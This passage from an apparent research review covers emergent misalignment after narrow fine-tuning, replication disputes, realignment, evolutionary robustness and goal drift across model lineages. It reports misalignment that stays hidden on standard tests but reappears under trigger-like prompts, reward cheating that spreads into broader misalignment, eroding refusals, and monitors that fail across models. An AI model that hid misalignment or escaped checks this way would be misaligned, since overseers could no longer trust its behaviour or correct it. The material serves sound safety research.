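| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added to the original model | up to 45.4% |

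This is strong evidence that the broad change works through structure the model had before the fine-tune. But the intervention also kept the model from learning to give bad advice, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may therefore prevent the model from representing a bad adviser at all. It was also much less effective on an already misaligned model, where removing the directions eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the change out of the weights failed.

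Nadaf also found that the loss is not flat along the corresponding directions in weight space, so flatness doesn't help explain why training moves along them so easily. The loss rises with the square of the distance, as it does along ordinary directions, and the total curvature along eight persona directions was 6.9 times that along eight random ones. This is consistent with the noise test, which disturbed a finished fine-tune in directions perpendicular to it. The curvature result suggests that a model wouldn't drift toward a new character unnoticed. Undirected noise would move the weights very little along any eight directions, so it is unlikely to cause such a change by itself.

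A rival account, proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training and exposes the base model's behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein cite the paper for the finding that misaligned activations closely resemble the base model's along one direction. But erosion can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The base models that Betley and colleagues trained also became far more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code.

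### The replication dispute

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the effect exists, but they disagree about how many models it affects, how much it depends on details of the data, and whether "broad" is the right word.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (correlation 0.67). Nadaf's smaller fine-tunes didn't reproduce the teaching control either. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

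The apparent size threshold probably applies to insecure code and not to misalignment from narrow fine-tuning in general, because insecure code seems to be a weak trigger. Wang and colleagues found that every kind of bad advice they tried caused more misalignment than insecure code did. All four models that Vetter and colleagues studied became misaligned, though none had more than 27 billion weights.

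Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the widest comparison, covering eight models and 13 datasets. They count a change as emergent only if fine-tuning caused it, both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training subject, and a loss of ability doesn't explain it. For each of eight behaviors, including deception, flattery and discrimination, they compute

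shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A rise from 10% to 28% is a shift of 0.2.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
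| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Model size doesn't predict the shift here. The two newest models changed least, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that the last one's unusual architecture may explain its small change, because their adapters reached the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. The high figure for Ministral may partly reflect lost ability. Each combination had just one training run, so small differences between models mean little.

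Copies trained on good answers to the same questions barely shifted, which supports the original claim that the content of the answers matters. A single rate can also miss changes that the benchmark detects. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code caused no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, yet discrimination shifted by 0.18.

The change in behavior is also predictably uneven across prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 822 real user prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Format also mattered, as rewriting advice as code without changing its content roughly halved the misalignment.

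They use this to dispute the persona explanation, arguing that a model that has turned into a villain should misbehave everywhere. When they told models to be evil, harmfulness had an average correlation with distance of only −0.08, although the correlations for the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. A character can also depend on context, as the fish recipes show, so uneven misbehavior doesn't rule out personas. It does count against the idea that fine-tuning replaces one character with another in every context.

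Li and colleagues give stronger evidence against a single shared direction for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had found that different fine-tunes converge on the same direction. In the Olmo model that Li and colleagues tested, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%. Nadaf, by contrast, found that code shares the persona subspace with the other subjects. These findings can both be right, because a subspace with several dimensions can contain perpendicular directions. Still, a monitor built from one misaligned model could fail on another.

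Researchers also disagree about whether only machine-written data causes broad misalignment. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about villains and domination and didn't reliably get misalignment, but they did get it with question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same pages. Zhang and colleagues then used human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, which also caused broad misalignment, with downvoted answers causing more than upvoted ones. The question-and-answer form seems to matter more than who wrote the text, though it's odd that the upvoted answers had any effect.

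### Retraining on good data

Broad misalignment seems easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which left 0.1% of its answers misaligned. Training it instead on good health advice left 0.5% misaligned. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so unrelated good data may suppress the broad misalignment without undoing the narrow change.

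Rao and colleagues warn that such rapid realignment can be an artifact. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then seemed immune to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model became misaligned again in the second risky round. The study covers one model and mostly one dataset, and it doesn't show that the GPT-4o results have the same cause. But it removes apparent evidence that retraining permanently protects a model.

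Retraining can also leave some misalignment that doesn't show up on standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The model looked aligned on ordinary questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training data, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

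Retraining in sequence leaves a small rate of misaligned answers, but mixing good and bad data hides a much larger one. A GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 25.0% of the time with the coding prompt. Even when trained on the teaching control, GPT-4.1 gave 7.1% misaligned answers if the questions had a similar classroom framing, though GPT-4o hardly changed.

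Stopping early avoids some of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the last safe checkpoint came at step 8 of 40, with 93% of the skill. These runs still became misaligned as training continued, so the result is compatible with the difficulty of learning a solution that stays narrow under further training.

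### Narrow good training

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model safer broadly. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started from a version of Mistral 7B that would help with anything. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. The models became significantly safer across a general benchmark. They also improved in categories that the researchers had carefully filtered out of the training data, such as weapons for the models trained on harassment.

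The safety examples came in four versions, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. Models trained on one narrow category also picked up the matching outlook. For instance, the model trained on the consequentialist version agreed more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones. The training therefore seems to have spread more than refusals, which may spread more easily than values because a model that declines one kind of request might simply decline more often. The four versions differed in how well they carried over to new situations, and the one that did best on familiar kinds of request didn't always carry over best.

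## Selection for robustness in evolving populations

When a population reproduces with copying errors, it can become more robust over time even though nothing rewards robustness directly. Robustness doesn't help the parent itself, but more of a robust parent's mutated offspring still work, so it tends to leave more descendants.

### Networks of equally fit genotypes

In biology, a neutral network is a set of equally fit genotypes linked by single mutations (the term is unrelated to neural networks). Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how a population spreads over such a network. In their model, all genotypes on the network reproduce equally fast, and genotypes off it reproduce so slowly that selection soon removes them.

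The members of a large population have more neutral neighbors, on average, than they would if the population wandered at random and visited every genotype equally often. The average equals the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of genotypes that are one mutation apart and a 0 for every other pair.

In a simple example with four genotypes, each has three possible mutations. A's mutations are all neutral and produce B, C or D. B, C and D each have one neutral mutation, back to A, and two fatal ones. If 30% of copies mutate, all of A's offspring survive, compared with 80% of the others' offspring. A still doesn't take over the population, because its mutated offspring are Bs, Cs and Ds.

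Unmutated copies leave the proportions as they are, so the population settles when mutation does too. This happens when each genotype's share P satisfies

λ · P(genotype) = sum of P over its neutral neighbors,

with the same λ for all of them. Here λP(A) = 3P(B) and λP(B) = P(A), so λ² = 3 and λ is √3, or about 1.73.

| | Neutral neighbors | Share if spread evenly | Share in a large evolving population |
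|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 25% | 36.6% |
| B, C and D, each | 1 | 25% | 21.1% |
| Average number of neutral neighbors | | 1.5 | 1.73 |

Summing the equation over all genotypes shows that λ is the average number of neighbors. The left side becomes λ, and on the right each genotype's share appears once for each of its neighbors. The largest eigenvalue is never below the plain average, and the two are equal only if every genotype has the same number of neutral neighbors. The mutation rate doesn't affect the result, as long as most of the population stays on the network.

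Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters, which reproduced at full speed only if they folded into a target shape. The network contained 51,028 sequences. Each sequence has 54 one-letter mutants, of which between 1 and 24 were neutral, with an average of 12.0. The largest eigenvalue was about 15.7. In populations of 10,000 molecules, the average number of neutral mutants reached that value whether the population started from a sequence with 5 of them or one with 24. About 29% of mutations were therefore neutral in these populations, compared with 22% across the network.

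### Why population size matters

The theorem requires a population large enough to contain many variants at once. Let N be the number of individuals and μ the number of mutations per copy. If Nμ is far below 1, nearly everyone has the same genotype. Harmful mutants die out, leaving the population unchanged, while a neutral mutant occasionally takes over. Over time, such a population visits every genotype equally often, so it gains no extra robustness. In the RNA simulations, the average stayed near 12.0 when Nμ was below 1, rose as Nμ grew, and leveled off once Nμ reached about 500.

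Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, confirmed the prediction in the laboratory with a P450 enzyme. They introduced an average of 1.4 mutations per gene in each generation and counted a mutant as functional if it had at least 75% of the starting enzyme's activity. One population had 435 mutants per generation, and all the functional ones contributed equally to the next. In 22 other runs, the population was a single sequence, and they replaced it with its mutant only if the mutant was functional.

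At the end of the experiment, 50% of new random mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the single-sequence populations. The large population's enzymes also withstood heat and chemicals better. This extra stability is a likely cause of the difference, since a very stable protein can lose some stability to a mutation and still fold. Bloom and colleagues ran only one large population, reasoning that a population that size evolves almost deterministically, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the outcome varies.

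They estimate that Nμ is 10 to 100 for typical bacterial proteins and probably much higher in many viruses, but too small in humans and other multicellular organisms for this mechanism to increase robustness. A chain of AI models in which developers keep one successor at each step resembles the single-sequence runs, so it wouldn't become more robust this way.

### Survival of the flattest

A robust type can even win against a type that reproduces faster. Suppose each copy has U mutations on average, and a share h of possible mutations are harmful. If mutations occur independently, the number of harmful ones per copy follows a Poisson distribution with mean hU, and a share exp(−hU) of copies has none. A type that makes w copies per generation therefore multiplies its undamaged members by

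w · exp(−hU).

Compare a fast, fragile type (w = 2.0, h = 0.8) with a slower, robust one (w = 1.6, h = 0.3):

| Mutations per copy, U | Growth of the fast type | Growth of the robust type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.55 |
| 0.45 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The types are equal when 2.0/1.6 = exp(0.5U), or U ≈ 0.45. Above that mutation rate, the slower-copying type wins, an effect called survival of the flattest. The name is slightly misleading because at high mutation rates the flattest type is also the fittest, if fitness means the growth of a type's working descendants and not just its copying speed.

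According to *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003), population geneticists long relied on a 1966 result by Kimura and Maruyama in which the average fitness of a population depends only on its fastest type and the mutation rate. That result assumes that the fastest type has no neutral mutations, which means h = 1 in the formula above. If h is 1 for every type, mutations harm every type equally, and selection has no differences in robustness to act on.

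The slower type can win even if it starts out rare. Wilke and Adami report that a single robust mutant can take over an established population if, and only if, its descendants would outgrow that population. The mutant's own copying speed has little effect on its chances.

The appendix of *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats the case of continuous traits, which are closer to a network's weights. There are d traits, and fitness falls off around its peak as a bell curve of width s. Each copy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every trait. If σ is much smaller than s, growth at equilibrium comes to about

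w · exp(−dσ/2s),

where w is the height of the peak. Take 100 traits, a wide peak with s = 100σ and a narrow one with s = 20σ. The exponential factor is 0.61 for the wide peak and 0.08 for the narrow one, so the narrow peak has to be more than seven times as high to win. With 1,000 traits it would have to be almost 500 million times as high. A network's weights wouldn't pay nearly such a penalty per dimension, because the loss barely changes along most directions.

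In this model, errors accumulate until selection removes them as fast as copying adds them. The variance of each trait is then about σs, compared with σ² from a single round of copying. On the wide peak, individuals typically differ from the optimum by about 10σ per trait, so measuring the damage from one round of noise would greatly understate the damage in the population.

### The error threshold

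The crossover between two types is different from the error threshold, the mutation rate above which mutation breaks up a type faster than selection can build it up. Above this threshold, the population scatters over genotypes that lack the type's adaptations.

In the example with the fast and robust types, suppose that damaged copies survive and multiply by 1.0 per generation. A type persists only if its undamaged members multiply faster than the damaged copies, so the fast type persists only below U ≈ 0.87 and the robust type only below 1.57. At the crossover of U = 0.45, selection could still maintain either type on its own, but just above that value the robust type wins the competition. At U = 1, the fast type would disappear even without the robust type.

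### Digital organisms

The best-known test of survival of the flattest used digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that dominated at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one that dominated at the higher rate. The two programs in each of these 12 pairs then competed directly at a range of mutation rates.

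In every pair, the faster program won at low mutation rates and the slower one won at high rates. Wilke and Adami add that, without mutations, two of the programs that lost at high rates copied themselves more than ten times as fast as the programs that beat them. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps in speed made the test harder for the slow programs, but it also means the competitions don't measure how often a high mutation rate produces a slow, robust type.

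The slow programs didn't need spare, unused code to tolerate errors, since populations with a fixed program length also became more robust at high mutation rates, though usually slower. Wilke and Adami suggest that such programs store their information more redundantly and give up some highly optimized functions, but they say the details are poorly understood.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and also saw the winner switch. But the mutation rate at which it switched, the critical rate, depended on the starting conditions. The software gives each program a random priority at the start, and the original study had reused one set of priorities for all the competitions within a pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities each time, the average critical rate rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations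 per copy. The rate rose in 8 of the 11 pairs with a clear result, but in one pair it fell from 3.5 to 0.5.

Comas and colleagues doubt that the results apply to viruses, because most of these critical rates lie above 1, which they take as the error threshold. That argument is weak, because the threshold varies with how much fitter a type is than its mutants and how many of its mutations are harmful. A simpler reason for doubt is that RNA viruses have measured mutation rates of around 1 per copy or lower, so they may rarely reach these critical rates.

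A later replication, *Mapping the Peaks*, compared the effects of mutations on the two kinds of program. The flat programs had more neutral mutations, more lethal ones, and fewer that were harmful but survivable. A plausible reason is that a lethal mutation removes one offspring from a lineage, while a mildly harmful one can persist and combine with others.

Evidence from living organisms that weren't under direct selection for robustness is mixed. *The evolution of robustness and fragility during long-term bacterial adaptation* followed the bacterium *E. coli* through 15,000 generations of adaptation and measured the effects of mutations in one of its enzymes, RNA polymerase. In the fitter bacteria, both helpful and harmful mutations changed fitness less, but their side effects on other traits were more severe. Overall fitness can therefore become more robust while other traits become more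 fragile, much as a network can keep its general ability but lose its refusals.

### Drift along a flat ridge

In a 2026 *PNAS* paper, Fachareldeen and Brenner studied how populations evolve when many continuous combinations of traits have the same maximum fitness. They combined a simplified mathematical model of mutation and selection with simulations over hundreds of generations. Their main result was that a bias appears, "directing evolving populations deterministically toward flatter regions" (quoted in Nield, 2026, *Evolution Might Not Be as Random as We Thought, New Study Finds*).

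A simple ridge shows how this can happen. Let x be the position along the ridge and y the distance from its top line, and let fitness be

1 − ½h(x)y²,

where h(x) is the curvature across the ridge at position x. Everyone exactly on the top line is equally fit. But mutation keeps pushing individuals off it, and they lose less fitness where h is small, so those on the flatter side leave more offspring. If the population's variance is Vx along the ridge and Vy across it, selection moves the average position in each generation by about

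−½ · Vx · Vy · h′(x),

where h′(x) is the slope of the curvature along the ridge. The minus sign means that the movement is toward lower curvature. If either variance is zero, the movement stops. This matches Fachareldeen and Brenner's account, in which the bias comes from the interaction between the population's variability and the shape of the landscape. It is also the continuous counterpart of the condition that Nμ must be large.

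Technion's *The Flat Side of Evolution* says that robustness can emerge this way without direct selection for it. Xinhua's *Study finds evolution favors paths that protect against future change* (2026) describes evolution as favoring the path with greater long-term stability. This doesn't require foresight, because the more robust individuals have more surviving offspring in the present generation.

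In an earlier model, *Survival of the Curviest*, populations also tended to end up at some positions rather than others that were equally fit. The model simulated 22 populations on a ridge shaped like a closed loop with sharp corners, with random variation in development and environment. Populations near a corner moved into it, and those that started at one tended to stay. This is probably because two stretches of the ridge meet at a corner, so a random displacement from there is more likely to end up near the ridge.

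### Gradient noise as a pull toward flatness

Ordinary training of a single network can also drift toward flatness, without a population. If the ridge is replaced by a valley whose floor has zero loss, the loss is ½h(x)y², where x is the position along the valley, y is the distance from its floor, and h(x) is the curvature across it. The slope along the valley is ½h′(x)y². This is zero on the floor, where y = 0, so the gradient there does not move the network along the valley.

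But training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, and the random differences between batches keep knocking the weights off the floor. If y fluctuates around zero with variance V and the learning rate is η, the average movement along the valley per step is

−½ · η · V · h′(x).

This is the formula for the ridge, with the learning rate in place of the population's variance along the ridge. It also fits the earlier finding that language models become sharper when the learning rate falls, since a lower rate weakens the pull toward flatness and usually shrinks the fluctuations.

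*Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025) adds the equivalent of small batches from neural network training to a model of an evolving population. The population gathers in regions where fitness varies little, even though no term in the model's equations rewards flatness. Moderate mutation rates strengthen the effect.

How strong the pull is in real training is less clear. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* derives how training with small batches would divide its time between two minima with the same loss if it ran forever. The time spent near minimum A, divided by the time near minimum B, is roughly

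(sharpness of B / sharpness of A)^(d/2),

where d is the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, training would spend about 145 times as long near A if B were just 1% sharper. With a million weights, it would practically never be near B.

These enormous ratios depend on the assumption that the curvature is the same in every direction, but measured spectra have a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones. A real training run also stops after a limited number of steps, so it may never cross from one minimum to another, even if the long-run odds strongly favor the flatter one. Drift along a connected valley is a more plausible mechanism because it doesn't require the weights to cross a barrier.

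Like gradient noise, overshooting at a high learning rate can keep the weights from settling at the bottom of a loss valley, and it can do so even when every step uses all the data. *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that such instabilities also favor flat minima, and reports that their effect persists in training with small batches and outweighs that of gradient noise. The flatness of a solution therefore isn't enough to show that gradient noise produced it.

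### Evolution strategies

Some researchers train networks with a method closer to biological evolution. An evolution strategy makes N noisy copies of the current weights in each round and scores them. It then moves the weights in the average direction of the noise, giving more influence to the copies that scored well. The method therefore raises the average score of the noisy copies, which can differ from the score of the network without noise. By the formula given earlier for the loss, small noise makes that average about

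s(θ) + ½σ² · Tr Hₛ,

where s is the score and Hₛ is its Hessian, whose trace is negative around a peak. Suppose σ is 0.02. A sharp peak with a score of 100 and a trace of −100,000 averages 80 under noise, while a flatter peak with a score of 90 and a trace of −10,000 averages 88. An evolution strategy would prefer the second peak.

In 2017, Joel Lehman and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated walking humanoid, then added random noise to the weights. The networks trained with an evolution strategy kept more of their performance than those trained with a genetic algorithm or a policy-gradient method, which follows an estimate of the reward's slope. Unlike the process in the neutral-network theorem, an evolution strategy rewards robustness, though only indirectly, through the scores of noisy copies of the network.

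A preference for flat regions may not be special to evolution strategies in large networks. When a network has very many weights, all the noise vectors have nearly the same length, so averaging over them is almost the same as averaging over random steps of one fixed length, as a finite-difference method does when it estimates a slope by trying small moves. Any preference for flat regions then comes from the size of the steps, and a finite-difference method with equally long steps should share it. Steps that barely disturb the network put little pressure on it to become flatter.

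Evolution strategies also add noise of their own to a large network. Along directions that don't affect the score, the average of N random vectors is not exactly zero, so the weights take a random walk. If the scores are scaled to have a variance of 1, then after T rounds with learning rate α each weight has wandered by about

α · √(T/N).

With α = 0.0005, 30 copies per round and 300 rounds, the weights wander by about 0.0016. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals stayed intact under noise of up to 0.001, which is less than this. If the score measured only math, selection would correct wandering that hurt math but not wandering that weakened refusals.

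### Networks that copy themselves

Shvartzman and Ram (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2024) ran the closest experiment to biological evolution in neural networks. They trained each network both to copy its own genotype and to classify images, and how well it classified them determined how many offspring it had. The mutations were the networks' own copying mistakes, so the researchers didn't have to set a mutation rate. They followed 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations.

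The share of mutations that were lethal fell over time, although fertility depended only on classification. This suggests that robustness can evolve in networks without being directly rewarded. But the lethal share is an incomplete measure of robustness, since the flat programs in *Mapping the Peaks* had more lethal mutations than the fast ones. The genotype in this experiment was also a code for building a network, which then learned its weights through training. Mutating that code is quite different from rounding learned weights or adding noise to them.

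## How goals change over many imperfect copies

A lineage is a chain of models, each made from the one before. Goal drift is change along a lineage in the outcomes the models pursue, as far as their behavior reveals them. A mutation that makes no visible difference in one copy can still contribute to goal drift, because the next copy inherits it and adds its own errors.

### How errors add up

Suppose each copy adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Independent errors partly cancel, so after k copies a weight has typically moved by σ√k. If every copy repeats the same error, the weight moves by kσ. With σ = 0.001:

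| Copies | Independent errors | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B's refusals survive noise of σ = 0.01 in more than 90% of random directions. Independent errors reach that distance after 100 copies and repeated errors after 10. (Noise from 100 copies adds up to a single draw of bell-curve noise with ten times the standard deviation, so experiments that add noise once do apply to the total.)

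The figure of 100 depends heavily on the width of the basin, which may be only 0.001, as discussed earlier. In that case the first copy already reaches the edge. In general, a basin of width b allows (b/σ)² copies if their errors are independent and b/σ if every copy repeats the same error. With independent errors, a basin a tenth as wide allows only a hundredth as many copies.

The calculation also assumes that nobody discards bad copies, and that the direction of the repeated error is no more harmful than a random one. Fine-tuning often breaks the second assumption, because refusals can collapse after a much smaller weight change along a fine-tuning direction than under noise.

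Real copying errors may have a random part and a small shared part. If the shared part moves a typical weight by β per copy, the total after k copies is

√(kσ² + k²β²).

If each copy adds the same shared change β and a random change of typical size σ, the accumulated shared change equals the typical accumulated random change after (σ/β)² copies. If β is a tenth of σ, this takes 100 copies, so a bias that is hard to notice in one copy can account for most of the change over a long lineage.

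### Rounding more than once

Converting a model to the same format a hundred times does no more damage than converting it once, because rounding doesn't change weights that are already on the grid. If the nearest permitted values are 0.05 and 0.07, a weight of 0.062 becomes 0.07, and rounding it again leaves it there. Round-to-nearest also rebuilds the same grid from the rounded weights, because each group's smallest and largest weights are at the grid's lowest and highest levels.

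Switching formats can add new errors. Suppose one format permits 0.05 and 0.07 and another permits 0.045 and 0.06. A weight of 0.059 converted directly to the second format rounds to 0.06. If it passes through the first format, it becomes 0.05 and then 0.045, so its error is 0.014 instead of 0.001.

Rounding a weight back and forth between two fixed grids can't move it very far. When the weight returns to a grid, its previous value there is still available, so each move is no larger than the one before. Apart from exact ties, the weight soon alternates between two values. Errors keep accumulating only if the grids keep changing.

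Fine-tuning between conversions moves the weights off the grid, so the next conversion makes fresh errors. It can also lose the fine-tuning. Once the weights sit on a grid with a step of 0.02, a fine-tune that moves each of them by 0.003 doesn't get any weight past the halfway point, and rounding to the same grid erases it. Someone could repeat these two steps a hundred times and end up where they started, while a hundred such fine-tunes without rounding could move a weight by 0.3. (If training widens a group's range, the grid shifts too, and a little of the change survives.)

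### Goals that nobody tests

Selection maintains capabilities better than goals because capabilities are easier to test. If a mutation makes a copy worse at math, the developer can detect this with a math test and discard the copy. A mutation that changes the model's goals without changing its scores is neutral with respect to the test, so selection doesn't remove it.

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of changing the model's goal. The share of lineages that still have the original goal after k successive copies is then 0.99ᵏ, which is 50% after 69 copies, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. The 1% is illustrative. Nobody has measured the real rate, which must vary greatly with the kind of copying. The calculation also treats a goal as either changed or not, while real changes are probably gradual and sometimes reverse.

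Making more candidates at each step doesn't slow this down. If a developer makes 20 copies and keeps the one with the best score, about one batch in five contains a copy with a changed goal, but that copy has only a 1-in-20 chance of being the best scorer. The chance per step is still 1%. (Kimura derived the same result for organisms, in which neutral mutations accumulate at the rate at which they arise, whatever the population's size.)

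How often goals change depends heavily on whether they affect scores. If a copy with a changed goal always got the best score, the developer would select one in about 18% of steps, and only 13% of lineages would still have their original goal after 10 steps. If the developer added a test that caught nine in ten changes, about 90% of lineages would still have their original goal after 100 steps.

Some evidence suggests that harmful changes can come with better scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its coding rewards and also became misaligned in unrelated ways. Safety training on chat prompts then made its chat answers look aligned, but it still misbehaved as an agent, so testing helps preserve a goal only in the situations the tests cover.

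A model's stated values can change without any loss of ability. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two popular instruction datasets and asked them 550 questions about contested topics at many points in training. On immigration, one dataset raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The other raised it by only 0.01 and made the model more supportive. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall, so a developer who checked only those would have found both versions acceptable.

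The inherited information can include the training objective. In Shvartzman and Ram's self-copying networks, the genotype sets the balance in training between classifying images and copying accurately. A copying error can therefore change the offspring's training objective and the mutation rate in later generations.

### Protected and exposed goals

Capability tests protect a goal to the extent that damage to the goal also reduces capability. This is more likely if the goal and capability depend on the same parts of the network.

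Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of weight space that affects only safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights, then kept only the part of a later fine-tune's weight change that lay along them. This preserved more of the benefit of fine-tuning on math than keeping random directions did, but also more of the harm from fine-tuning on harmful data. When they fine-tuned models on math data mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the weight change along the safety directions, the harm and the gain in math fell together.

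These results suggest that safety and general learning rely on the same directions in the network, at least as far as linear analysis can show. This overlap should help protect against random errors, because noise that damages the shared directions would tend to lower math scores too. It protects much less against training, because a fine-tune can use those directions to improve math and weaken refusals at once, as many harmless fine-tunes do.

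A goal is easier to change if it comes only from a small amount of training at the end. Developers can avoid this by starting to train the goal during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for an ordinary model given the same later training. But a model pretrained with extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so pretraining doesn't simply determine a model's later values.

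*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests how well such values persist by training models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material after their safety training. All the models then did worse on tests of values, but those that had learned the values from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the others. Learning the values early did not clearly protect refusals. The success rate of a standard set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought it back to about 2%.

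Refusals and values can therefore drift at different rates. Refusals may change more easily, in which case using them to measure drift would overestimate how fast deeper goals change.

### Model family trees

The largest record of real lineages is on Hugging Face. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) assembled family trees from 1.86 million models there. The tree for one of IBM's Granite models, for example, has 147 members over five generations. The base model has 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

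This pattern seems to be common, since Laufer and colleagues say that quantized copies and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants. Rounding errors in public models therefore mostly stay in the quantized copy, while changes from fine-tuning get passed on.

The study compared models by their labels and documentation, such as license, languages and listed task, not by their weights or behavior. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce.

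Suppose every child shares a change of size β from the parent and also has its own random change of size σ. The squared distance from parent to child is then β² + σ², and the squared distance between siblings is 2σ². Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only if the shared change is larger than the individual one (β > σ).

The traits also drifted in consistent directions:

| Trait | Pairs in which child differs from parent | Changes that fit a single ordering | Direction |
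|---|---|---|---|
| License | 15% | 84% | From commercial and restrictive toward permissive |
| Task | 23% | 95% | From extracting features toward generating and classifying |

Over the generations, fewer languages were also listed for each model, increasingly only English, and documentation shrank to about half the length of the parent's. Some of this happened because fine-tuning software often fills in the documentation itself, and about 30% of derivative models have text saying so. The study shows that when people make directed changes in similar ways, the shared changes outweigh the random ones within a single generation, but we can't infer from this that goals drift the same way.

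Successive releases from one company also form a lineage, though a looser one. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values measured in GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more tightly clustered from release to release. New releases often involve new pretraining, so this probably reflects the developers' choices more than inheritance from earlier models.

### Subliminal learning

A trait can pass from one model to another without anyone copying the changed weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait by training on another model's outputs, even when those outputs never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure:

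1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student," a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
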